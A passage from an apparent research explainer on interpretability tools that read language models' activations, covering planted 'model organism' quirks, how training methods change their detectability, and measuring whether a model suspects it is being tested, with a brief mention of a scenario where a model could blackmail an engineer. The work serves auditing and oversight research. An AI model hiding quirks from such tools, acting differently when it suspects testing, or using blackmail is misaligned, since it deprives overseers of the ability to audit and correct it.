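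The best confirmation comes from evidence that the explainer's errors can't influence, such as the training data in the Russian case. Intervening on the subject network can provide similar evidence, as long as the explainer didn't choose the intervention to get the expected answer.

### Beliefs nobody planted

Most evidence that verbalizers reveal more than the text does comes from planted secrets, which may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that training a model on a narrow subject tends to leave traces of that subject in its activations even on unrelated text. If the word "moon" keeps turning up in activations from a conversation about tax, an auditor can guess that it is the secret. The causes of natural behaviour are usually already in the prompt, so they don't look out of place in the activations.

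How easily a tool can uncover a planted secret also depends on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Some versions were still much easier to read than others with activation oracles and three other tools.

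The training method that made a quirk easiest to read varied with the quirk, the tool and the model. But quirks were often harder to read when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural habit forms. They were generally much harder to read in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. An oracle's success at reading secret words therefore depends partly on how the model learned them.

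*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that a model with a planted habit keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations look natural. These checks would make planted cases more realistic, though a researcher still has to choose what to plant.

Bazzani and Mossing tested an NLA on facts that nobody had planted but that researchers could look up: a blogger's age, the period of an old book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for these facts, giving it either the text or the NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

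This is encouraging, because no out-of-place detail gives these facts away. But the verbalizer began as a copy of Qwen, and it could have inferred the writer's language itself from phrasing preserved in the activation. The result shows that an NLA can report information that Qwen fails to report when asked, but it doesn't show whether Qwen had drawn the conclusion itself. The scores for historical period also fell later in training while reconstruction kept improving, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful explainer.

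Whether a model suspects it is being tested is even harder to check, because nobody can look up the answer. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this measure tracks the model's beliefs by changing things that should affect those beliefs. Suspicion in the explanations generally fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. It rose when they added a "this is a test" direction to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it.

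The more realistic prompts are weak evidence, because a verbalizer that only recognised test questions would respond the same way. Adding the direction is a better check, because the explanations changed even on tests where the model never mentioned being tested. But the researchers supplied that direction, so it is another planted signal. The result shows that the NLA can detect suspicion of that form, but not whether natural suspicion takes the same form.

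The percentages aren't calibrated either. A transcript counts as suspicious if any of 50 sampled explanations mentions a test. If the grader wrongly and independently flagged one explanation in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use it only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.
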